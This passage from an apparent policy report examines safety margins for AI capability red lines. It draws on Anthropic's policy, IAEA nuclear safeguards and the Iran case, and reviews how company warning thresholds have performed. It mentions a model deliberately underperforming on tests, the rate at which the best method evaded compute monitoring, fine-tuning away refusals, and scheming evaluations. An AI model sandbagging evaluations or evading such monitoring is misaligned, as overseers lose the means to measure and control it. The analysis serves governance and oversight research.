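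Equal ratios between time horizons can also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin within the 2-to-30-minute range would provide much less protection than its ratio suggests. Any plausible red line would be above 30 minutes, where the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular.

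Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't reliably detect when a model reached most of the warning levels in the table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Before states could use a threshold of this kind, someone would have to write and time much longer tasks, and paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

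### The margins on offer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was early in putting numbers on a margin. It measured the margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern.

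A model that narrowly avoids triggering a test may have four times as much effective compute by the next one. That leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for everything else, including growth during testing and errors in the tests. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a factor of 1.5 would last about two months, which leaves very little room for error. The policy offset this by counting a model as dangerous if further work costing under 1% of its training budget would make it so. It also required Anthropic to pause training if the next level's security measures were not ready. Without that requirement, the buffer would have been far too small to cover six months of preparation.

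A buffer in effective compute has an advantage over one in months because tests automatically come sooner when progress speeds up. But nobody could directly measure the factor of six, which was the distance between a test score and a dangerous ability that no model had yet shown. If a model triggered a test and Anthropic concluded that the buffer was larger than six and the model was not close to dangerous, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that later, more dangerous levels might need tests at every doubling, or a wider buffer.

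One can also state the whole margin in months, as nuclear inspectors do for weapons material. In the worked example it would be

*E* + *L* + *D* × log₂*u* = 3 + 6 + 4.3 ≈ 13 months

An error factor of two adds one doubling time to the margin. The developer would then have to act once it forecast that a model would reach the red line within 13 months. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when a threshold will be reached. Months are easy for officials to understand and compare with a lead time. But the forecast depends on the doubling time, so uncertainty about pace remains.

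*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), measured the margin as a gap in risk. It looked at how much risk other industries accept of a single event that kills at least 1,000 people. The maximum ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, and the level that regulators considered broadly acceptable was usually about a hundred times lower. The paper tentatively suggested placing the threshold for Anthropic's fourth safety level within the range of maximums and the threshold for its third level a hundred times lower. A company that set the upper threshold at one event in 10,000 years would therefore set the lower one at one in a million years. Both thresholds apply to the risk before safeguards.

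The IAPS gap, a factor of a hundred, is based on what other industries tolerate, not on how fast AI risk grows or how well anyone can estimate it. Even for ransomware, Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the success rate differed sevenfold. The risk could also cross most of the gap at once if a new model solved the hardest step of an attack. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) favour risk thresholds in principle but consider the estimates too unreliable to decide on directly, so they would have companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The IAPS gap may be most useful in a similar way, as a reason for having two levels and a starting point for placing them.

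The Berkeley group gives most of its recommendations in words rather than numbers. They would put the threshold where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave room before the increase becomes "severe". They define substantial as greater than detectable, which is cautious but hard to combine with their own confidence-interval test. Showing that an effect is smaller than something barely detectable takes a very large trial, and almost every model would fail a small one. They also propose that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because they think people can get round virtually all of them. For models whose weights a developer intends to publish, their example is a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. If experts scored 80 on a test and people without help scored 20, the threshold would be 50. Whether the remaining 30 points are a wide margin depends on how quickly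 models improve, and a model's score may well pass through the middle of the range in a single release.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin but doesn't set its size, so two companies could use very different margins and both comply. Companies that sign the Code are expected to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas. Two correspond to the parts of the formula: the sources of risk, such as a model's capabilities improving after the assessment, and the assessment itself, such as testers failing to bring out the model's full ability. The third is how well safeguards work, since users may get round them or switch them off. This is a good list of what a margin is for, and a regulator could reasonably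 ask a company to put a figure on each item.

Even a regulator with a formula for the margin, such as dividing the threshold by 8.5, couldn't apply it to many company thresholds, because they aren't stated in precise numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of 25% for setting thresholds in numbers. Only the highest threshold for AI research had a fairly precise number, and the policy didn't explain how Anthropic would measure it. For biological weapons, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

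Open-weight models need a wider margin than any of these. Tse and colleagues proposed a lower threshold for them in November 2026 but did not say how much lower. They worry that outsiders may train the models further and that safeguards may not last, and they cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. The lead time in the formula never ends for these models, because others can keep improving them indefinitely. If further training by outsiders could double a model's capability, the divisor in the worked example would rise from 8.5 to 17, and the warning level would fall from 19 hours to about 9. The companion framework recommends staged release for models in the yellow zone, which delays the irreversible step of releasing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first.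 The company then widened access and released the weights last.

### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Everything so far assumes that warning signs appear before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no one can rely on this. They point out that a buffer works only if precursor capabilities exist, testers can detect them, and the gap between them and the dangerous capability is large enough. If the gap is small, a model might cross it between two tests. A single underlying improvement might also produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together, with no warning.

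A model's measured abilities can jump without any retraining. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common kind of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A tester who saw the 5% would have thought the model far from dangerous, and no testing interval based on training compute would have triggered a new test.

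In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should have to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that development should stop if the justification is inadequate. They accept that some abilities predictably come before others, such as basic programming before writing code with a well-hidden back door, but they think no one can currently rigorously justify the order in general or the size of the gap between abilities.

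Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, assume that general AI capabilities will not jump as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They place no limit on how fast capabilities may grow in calendar time, since AI could accelerate the research. If they are right, a margin measured in compute is safer than one measured in months. But their assumption concerns *general* capabilities, whereas a red line usually concerns a particular one. METR's smooth trend averages over more than a hundred tasks, and performance on individual tasks looks much less smooth. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore suddenly cross a red line that depends on one difficult skill, even if the average hardly changed.

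To address the worry about order, a regime can choose precursors that are parts of the forbidden task. In the biological example, a model that can help a novice with every step can also help with any one of them, so it can't cross the red line before it reaches the warning level. The gap between the two could still be too small, because a model could learn all the steps it lacks at once and go from below the warning level to past the red line in one release.

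Jumps from better tools are easier to deal with in principle, because they are measurement error: the model had the ability all along. One could put a factor of 14, the ratio between 71% and 5%, into the formula as *u*, although success rates and time horizons are not really the same kind of quantity. That would make the divisor about 60 and the warning level for a 160-hour red line under 3 hours. It would be much better to work harder to get the best out of a model before each test, and to repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better method. Neither step helps against a model that deliberately underperforms, and no finite margin covers that case.

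Barnett and Thiergart seem to be right that a margin cannot *prove* a model safe. That doesn't make a narrower margin, or none, better, and they don't claim it does. They want developers to stop where the assumptions fail. Governments unwilling to order a stop still have to decide when to act, and an imperfect trigger is more useful to them than none. Governments could also collect the evidence that Barnett and Thiergart find missing. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for an internal forecast of a model's capabilities before each training run. If developers lodged such forecasts with a regulator and compared them with the results, the size of past surprises would give an estimate of *u*. There may be few generations of models left in which to do this, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

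### The price of a wide margin

Too narrow a margin can lead to a permanent breach, but a wider one causes more false alarms. The fisheries rule tolerates a 5% chance of a missed breach, which makes sense if a missed breach is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, since 5% × 19 equals 95% × 1. For a biological weapon the ratio should be far higher. Suppose it is 1,000. If errors follow the bell curve, and an error factor of 2 was right for the 5% rule, the factor rises only to about 3.7 and the divisor from 8.5 to 16. Extreme caution about errors would then require a fairly modest increase in the margin. But the bell curve is too optimistic here, because it puts a fourteenfold error like the one with GPT-4 Turbo more than six standard deviations out, making it practically impossible.

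Misjudging the pace causes problems in either direction. If a regulator assumes a doubling time of four months and it is actually seven, an accurately measured model will trigger the warning almost 23 months before it reaches the red line. The developer may then have to pay for tight security and restrict useful work for more than a year longer than necessary. If the regulator assumes seven months and it is actually four, the margin only just covers the nine months of testing and preparation and leaves nothing for error. Assuming too slow a pace is the worse mistake where a breach is permanent, so it makes sense to start from the faster estimate.

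False alarms also change how people behave. If 20 new models come out in a year and only one is within reach of a red line, a warning level low enough to flag that model and nine others produces nine false alarms, and officials will probably give the real one less attention than it deserves. Developers will press for a higher level or different tests, often with good reason. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a test that went off too early would have paused a training run until the company had written a better test.

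Testing in two stages can reduce this burden. Anthropic's policy allowed for a simple multiple-choice test first, with a thorough evaluation only for models that did well on it. A regulator could set the first threshold very low, since a false alarm there would lead only to the second test. The second stage would need a narrower margin, because by then the testers would have made *u* as small as they could. A model that triggered the first stage could also get a full test every month instead of every three months. At METR's 130.8-day doubling time, monthly testing alone would cut the divisor from 8.5 to about 6.2, without changing the six months the developer has for its safeguards.

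## Measuring the margin in time, as nuclear safeguards do

For decades, nuclear inspectors have measured margins in weeks and months. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors check whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing, because they can't check the promise directly and a test explosion would reveal a violation too late. They try to detect the loss before anyone could have turned the material into a bomb, so they need to define how much material a bomb requires and how long the conversion would take.

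### Significant quantities and conversion times

The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity and defines it as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

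Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates are deliberately pessimistic and assume that the state already has the factories, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
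|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound or mixture | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's timeliness goals, listed in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, set how soon inspectors should detect a loss and therefore how often they visit. The 2022 edition has the same quantities and conversion times. Each goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in its row, so a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb components almost three weeks before the next inspection.

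### Inspecting a plutonium store

A store might hold 400 kg of separated plutonium (plutonium already extracted from used fuel) as oxide powder in 200 cans of 2 kg each. Four cans make a significant quantity, and the goal is to detect the diversion of that much within one month, so inspectors have to check the store about 12 times a year.

Inspectors don't need to open every can. The IAEA's "high" detection probability is 90%. If four cans were empty, a random sample of 87 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The "low" probability is 20%, for which 11 cans are enough.

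If all 87 sampled cans are in order, the inspector can conclude that probably nobody has emptied four cans since the last visit. The same sample would miss a single empty can more often than not. Someone could take a little powder from every can without emptying any, so inspectors also have to weigh and measure. They cannot learn from the result whether the state has plutonium it never declared, or what the state might do the next day.

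An alarm doesn't prove diversion either. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests at 5% or less. If a test with a 5% rate were run every month, an honest operator would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm starts an inquiry. The IAEA also treats some events, such as a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in, as possible anomalies even when no material seems to be missing.

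### Too large and too slow?

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that a bomb needs much less material than the IAEA assumes. Such critics put the plutonium needed at between 1 and 8 kg, depending mainly on the designers' skill, so the official figure, called the significant quantity, is at the top of their range. Lowering it would require much more inspection. If it were 1 kg, a single missing can would matter, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 cans to have a 90% chance of finding it.

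Critics of the IAEA's timing goals can cite the agency's own rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. A detection goal of one month doesn't meet that rule when conversion takes 7 to 10 days.

The 8 kg figure is partly justified because the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity allows for unavoidable losses during conversion and manufacture, and isn't the same as a critical mass. A beginner who lost a quarter of the 8 kg would have 6 kg left, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained. That is a fair defence of the figure for a state's first bomb, but a weak one for a state with experienced designers. Lowering the figure also wouldn't make measurements more accurate. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% already has an uncertainty of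 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had nearly built a weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to those they had been visiting. This was the worst failure of safeguards, and it had little to do with either number. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces it to agreements designed around declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. It later adopted a state-level approach, in which it analyses the plausible routes by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity and plans its inspections around them. It can accept longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of hidden material.

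This seems to address the Iraqi problem better than a smaller number would have. But the plan for each state is an internal IAEA document, so outsiders can't easily check whether the agency treats similar states alike.

### Iran since June 2025

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran based its limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted to raise it from two or three months to at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to detect a breach and governments would have time to respond. To achieve this, they limited the number of working centrifuges, the level of enrichment (3.67%) and the stock of enriched uranium (300 kg). The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks, which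 was shorter than the IAEA's timeliness goal.

Much of the fall came from uranium enriched to 60%. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, usually around 90%, is done well before uranium reaches 60%. Reactor fuel at 4.5% already represents about 71% of the effort needed to reach 80%.

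The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began. On 30 July it reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that verification of the highly enriched uranium was overdue. By November the agency had also lost "continuity of knowledge" at the bombed sites, the unbroken record that lets inspectors link what they find on one visit to what they measured on the last. Inspectors had visited some undamaged sites under a September agreement reached in Cairo, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the stockpile.

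In February 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly going to the entrance of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused, replying that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in the following months inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant.

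Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In June, a memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The head of the IAEA expected visits to follow, but Iran would allow them only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). In mid-November the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant the day before the first attacks (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

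The one-month goal gave a warning by mid-July 2025, when verification was late by a standard the agency had published long before the crisis. But that warning has now applied continuously for about 17 months, and it would be the same whether the uranium was still in its tunnel or on its way to a hidden plant. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but no inspector has measured it since the attacks. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that the success of renewed inspections would depend on the scale and degree of access.

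A margin measured in months is therefore only as reliable as the inspectors' access. The IAEA treats a refusal of access as an anomaly in itself, a practice that would be worth copying in an AI agreement because the refusal may be the last clear signal inspectors get. The Iranian case also weakens one of Baker's reasons for optimism, which was that states could bring themselves to disclose the locations of sensitive data centres because nearly all had done so for nuclear facilities. Iran declared its new plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day. The declaration may not have caused the attack, but the timing would probably make other governments more wary of listing their data centres.

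### What would count as a significant quantity of AI

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material because inspectors can count them and nobody can copy them. In his rough calculations, Baker assumes that a violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 specialised chips running for a year. Running 40,000 chips for three months would provide the same computing power as the lower figure. Nuclear inspectors call this problem protracted diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in many small amounts, and they look for it by balancing the accounts over a longer period. Data centre inspectors would also have to add up computing power over time and across sites.

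Other proposals borrow the IAEA's methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the agency's layers of inspections, cameras and satellite images as a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chips automatically produce verifiable logs of how much compute a developer has used for training, much as nuclear plants keep operating records for inspectors.

For declared data centres, detection could be much faster than in the nuclear case. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes using a power meter to detect the regular rhythm of training in a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. Over a long training run, this method catches most attempts at concealment within a day. The best evasion method in the paper still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute. A meter can't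 help with undeclared data centres, and Iraq exploited the same weakness in nuclear safeguards.

The more basic difficulty is that a significant quantity of chips would not stay fixed. The IAEA could use the same 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. If developers got three times as much out of each unit of compute every year, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need about 370 three years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips may be hard to exempt, because developers can also combine small data centres for one large job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly argues that as the necessary facility shrinks, inspectors can still keep known chips under control, but finding hidden ones becomes intractable.

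Model weights fit the analogy worst. The significant quantity would be one copy, because one copy can be duplicated any number of times. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 13 minutes. The thief also leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the weights, as inspectors count cans of plutonium, would find nothing missing.

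### Conversion times for a model

For AI, the equivalent of conversion time would be the time needed to get from a permitted model to a forbidden capability. No figures have been agreed, but a rough table modelled on the IAEA's might look like this.

| Starting point | Remaining step | Plausible conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| A model that has the ability but refuses to use it | Fine-tuning to remove the refusals | Hours to days |
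| A model that could do the task with better tools | Adding the tools and a better way of working | Days to weeks |
| A model that lacks some of the skills | Further training on specialised data | Weeks to months |
| Chips but no suitable model | Training from the beginning | Months to more than a year |

These ranges are guesses, and the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions would shorten most of them. If the cheater had already collected the data, built the tools and practised on a smaller model, only the computing time would be left, and the first two rows might shrink to hours. Visiting inspectors couldn't meet a timeliness goal of a few hours, so a regime would need to continuously monitor models that run on a company's servers. Monitoring wouldn't work for published weights, so the decision has to be made before release.

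Only the last two rows leave enough time for anything like periodic inspection. The growth formula for margins also describes these rows best, because they depend on compute and the pace of progress.

### A window that shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country would have to respond if a rival secretly broke an agreement to pause frontier AI. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader and gains less from this as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After one year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though neither country's visible capabilities have changed.

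A fixed timeliness goal would therefore become too slow. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find a breach within a year, and the follower starts cheating a year into the pause. If inspectors discover this ten months later, they have met the goal, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Gan also asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has a response window of *w* months, then

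chance of discovery in time = 1 − exp(−*m* × *w*)

With the payoffs in the example, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter a country, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the pause. As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to keep the chance at 32%, which makes monitoring more expensive. In month 19 the window falls below about 6.9 months, and monitoring would then cost each country more than it gains from the pause. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme, this would happen in month 11 instead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and the pause would never be worth the cost.

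By the IAEA's 90% standard, 32% is low, though the comparison is loose because the IAEA's figure refers to checking declared material, not finding a secret programme. In Gan's example, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of discovery in time on the first day, and a 90% chance would take more than three times as much monitoring. Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, without evidence, so the dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The shrinking of the window depends much less on those payoffs, because it follows from the growth in computing power.

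Negotiators could slow the margin's shrinkage by limiting new chips during a pause, much as the 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, considers also destroying existing chips to lengthen the breakout time. It defines this as the time from a group's first attempt to build a superintelligence to its success. The drafters weren't convinced that the extra time justified destroying chips, because they thought inspectors could track chips and verify their use. They also noted that doing so would add time only if algorithms stopped improving.

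## How AI warning thresholds have performed so far

AI companies began to reach their own warning thresholds in early 2025. The short record since then gives some idea of how much notice the thresholds provided and how well the companies could tell when a model had reached the next level up. The levels in the table are the closest thing to red lines that anyone has tested models against, but they fall short of red lines because a company may still release a model above them.

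| Date | Model | Risk area | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | Biology | Close to the "High" level |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The next model may well need stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert threshold reached, Critical level not reached |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold not ruled out, so safeguards switched on as a precaution |
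| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert threshold reached; Critical level at first not ruled out, later ruled out |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Alert threshold reached, Critical level not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
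| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Below the threshold, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Alert threshold reached, Critical level not reached |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold for known weapons reached, threshold for novel ones not reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | AI research | No significant acceleration of the whole process |
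| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold not reached |

The first cyber alert gave people outside Google no warning when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had launched the model in late March without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments.

### How much notice the companies had

In biology, Anthropic's warning came about three months before the release of the model it concerned. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 followed on 22 May. Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass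 casualties. It had not established that the model needed these protections.

Three months would not have been long enough to build those protections. Anthropic published its plans for them on 15 October 2024, when its teams were already working on real-time filters for questions and answers, access controls, and tighter security for the weights. The work therefore took at least seven months, and a company that started only at the February warning would have finished more than four months late. Allowing seven months for safeguards instead of six raises the divisor in the margin formula's worked example from 8.5 to about 10.

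OpenAI had slightly more warning, at just under five months. In February 2025 it published a system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The card described the company's models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, although it too lacked definitive evidence.

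According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google's first model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company could not at first rule out that it had already reached the Critical level. The alert is supposed to come at least one assessment before a model reaches the Critical level. Further analysis satisfied Google that Deep Think was below that level, but if it had not been, the alert would have provided no lead time.

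The amount of warning varied far more in cyber. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google thought that a revised model might reach the Critical level within a few months. Almost a year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) still placed the company's newest model between the two levels, as ConductAtlas recorded. OpenAI announced on 10 December 2025 that it would plan as if each new model could reach High in cyber, because its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating. Much of this difference may come from the wording of the thresholds, since OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, while Google's concerns the harm that results.

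Some of the strictest measures didn't depend on a threshold. Anthropic released its mid-2026 model in two forms, and the one for general use, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. By then, Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity restriction reflects well on Anthropic's judgment but not on its policy, since an outsider could not have used the policy to predict the restriction or to object if the company had left it out.

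### The Shanghai results

The companies made all these judgements themselves, each using its own levels. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory, placed 18 models from seven developers in China, the United States and France on one scale of green, yellow and red zones. When testing ended on 10 July 2025, no model had reached a red zone, which would have required its developer to suspend development or release.

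| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical threats | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | Tested but given no zone |

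The all-green result for cyber attacks is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the laboratory tested Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had already reached Google's alert threshold for cyber. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber attacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. Such a decline within the green zone is arguably a more useful early warning than which zone a model falls in.

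Persuasion had the opposite problem, because the yellow line can't be used to pick out models that deserve a closer look if most models are already in the yellow zone. Four months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach Google's alert threshold for harmful manipulation, so that threshold was evidently higher or measured something else.

The laboratory's later edition (version 1.5, February 2026) updated five of the areas with harder scenarios and tests of possible safeguards. It did not update biological and chemical threats, where the first edition's conclusions had been least certain.

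### When tests stop ruling anything out

Tests of precursor capabilities are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one, so they are of little use once models score close to full marks, which researchers call saturation. The developer then loses its main source of reassurance but still has no proof of danger, so it can conclude only that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. Google treats this as a formal category and applies safeguards as if the model might be at the Critical level.

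Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's main hacking test, but it solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google had already retired its other hacking tests because they added little information. The first version could barely distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from a much stronger model, and the second could not show how close the model was to succeeding. Even if the 13 challenges were a random sample of the attacks that matter, a score of zero would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%.

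Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology that Deep Think had reached, even though it scored higher on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting in virology. Between the two ratings, Google had revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of mainly on capability. There were decent reasons for the lower rating, since outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for trained users but gave people with less training little help and sometimes made them do worse. But outsiders could not tell how much of the change in rating came from this evidence and how much from the new definition. Under an agreement between states, a developer that changes its scale should probably have to keep reporting results on the old one for a while.

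Trials with real people measure the danger more directly, but they are slow. To judge the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google drew on early results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial that included the older model. The trial compared novices who had AI help in a real laboratory with novices who had only the internet. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. This is some evidence that the precautions of mid-2025 were a response to a false alarm, at least for novices. The paper came nine months after Claude Opus 4, too late to affect any decision about that model, and it doesn't cover the models people use now.

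Precautions can also affect harmless requests, though engineers can reduce this. Fable 5 hands some biology questions to a less capable model, and this caught many harmless questions about symptoms and lab results. An August 2026 update cut these handovers by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Developers can also err in the other direction. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a threshold defined by the final, dangerous capability biases assessors towards "not crossed", because they can nearly always point to some part of the capability that is still missing. Its example is Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic applied the protections for both thresholds anyway, according to a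 summary by gentic.news. The post argues that if Anthropic had set an intermediate level in advance, the same partial evidence would have counted towards escalation, and the company would have had to justify not acting.

This bias is compatible with the "cannot rule out" judgements because the effect of uncertainty depends on who has to prove what. In 2025 Anthropic's rule was to act unless it could show that Opus 4 was safe, so uncertainty led to action. Under a rule that requires action only after a positive finding, the same uncertainty would be a reason to wait. A treaty would need to specify which rule applies at each level, or two states could interpret the same results in opposite ways.

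### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

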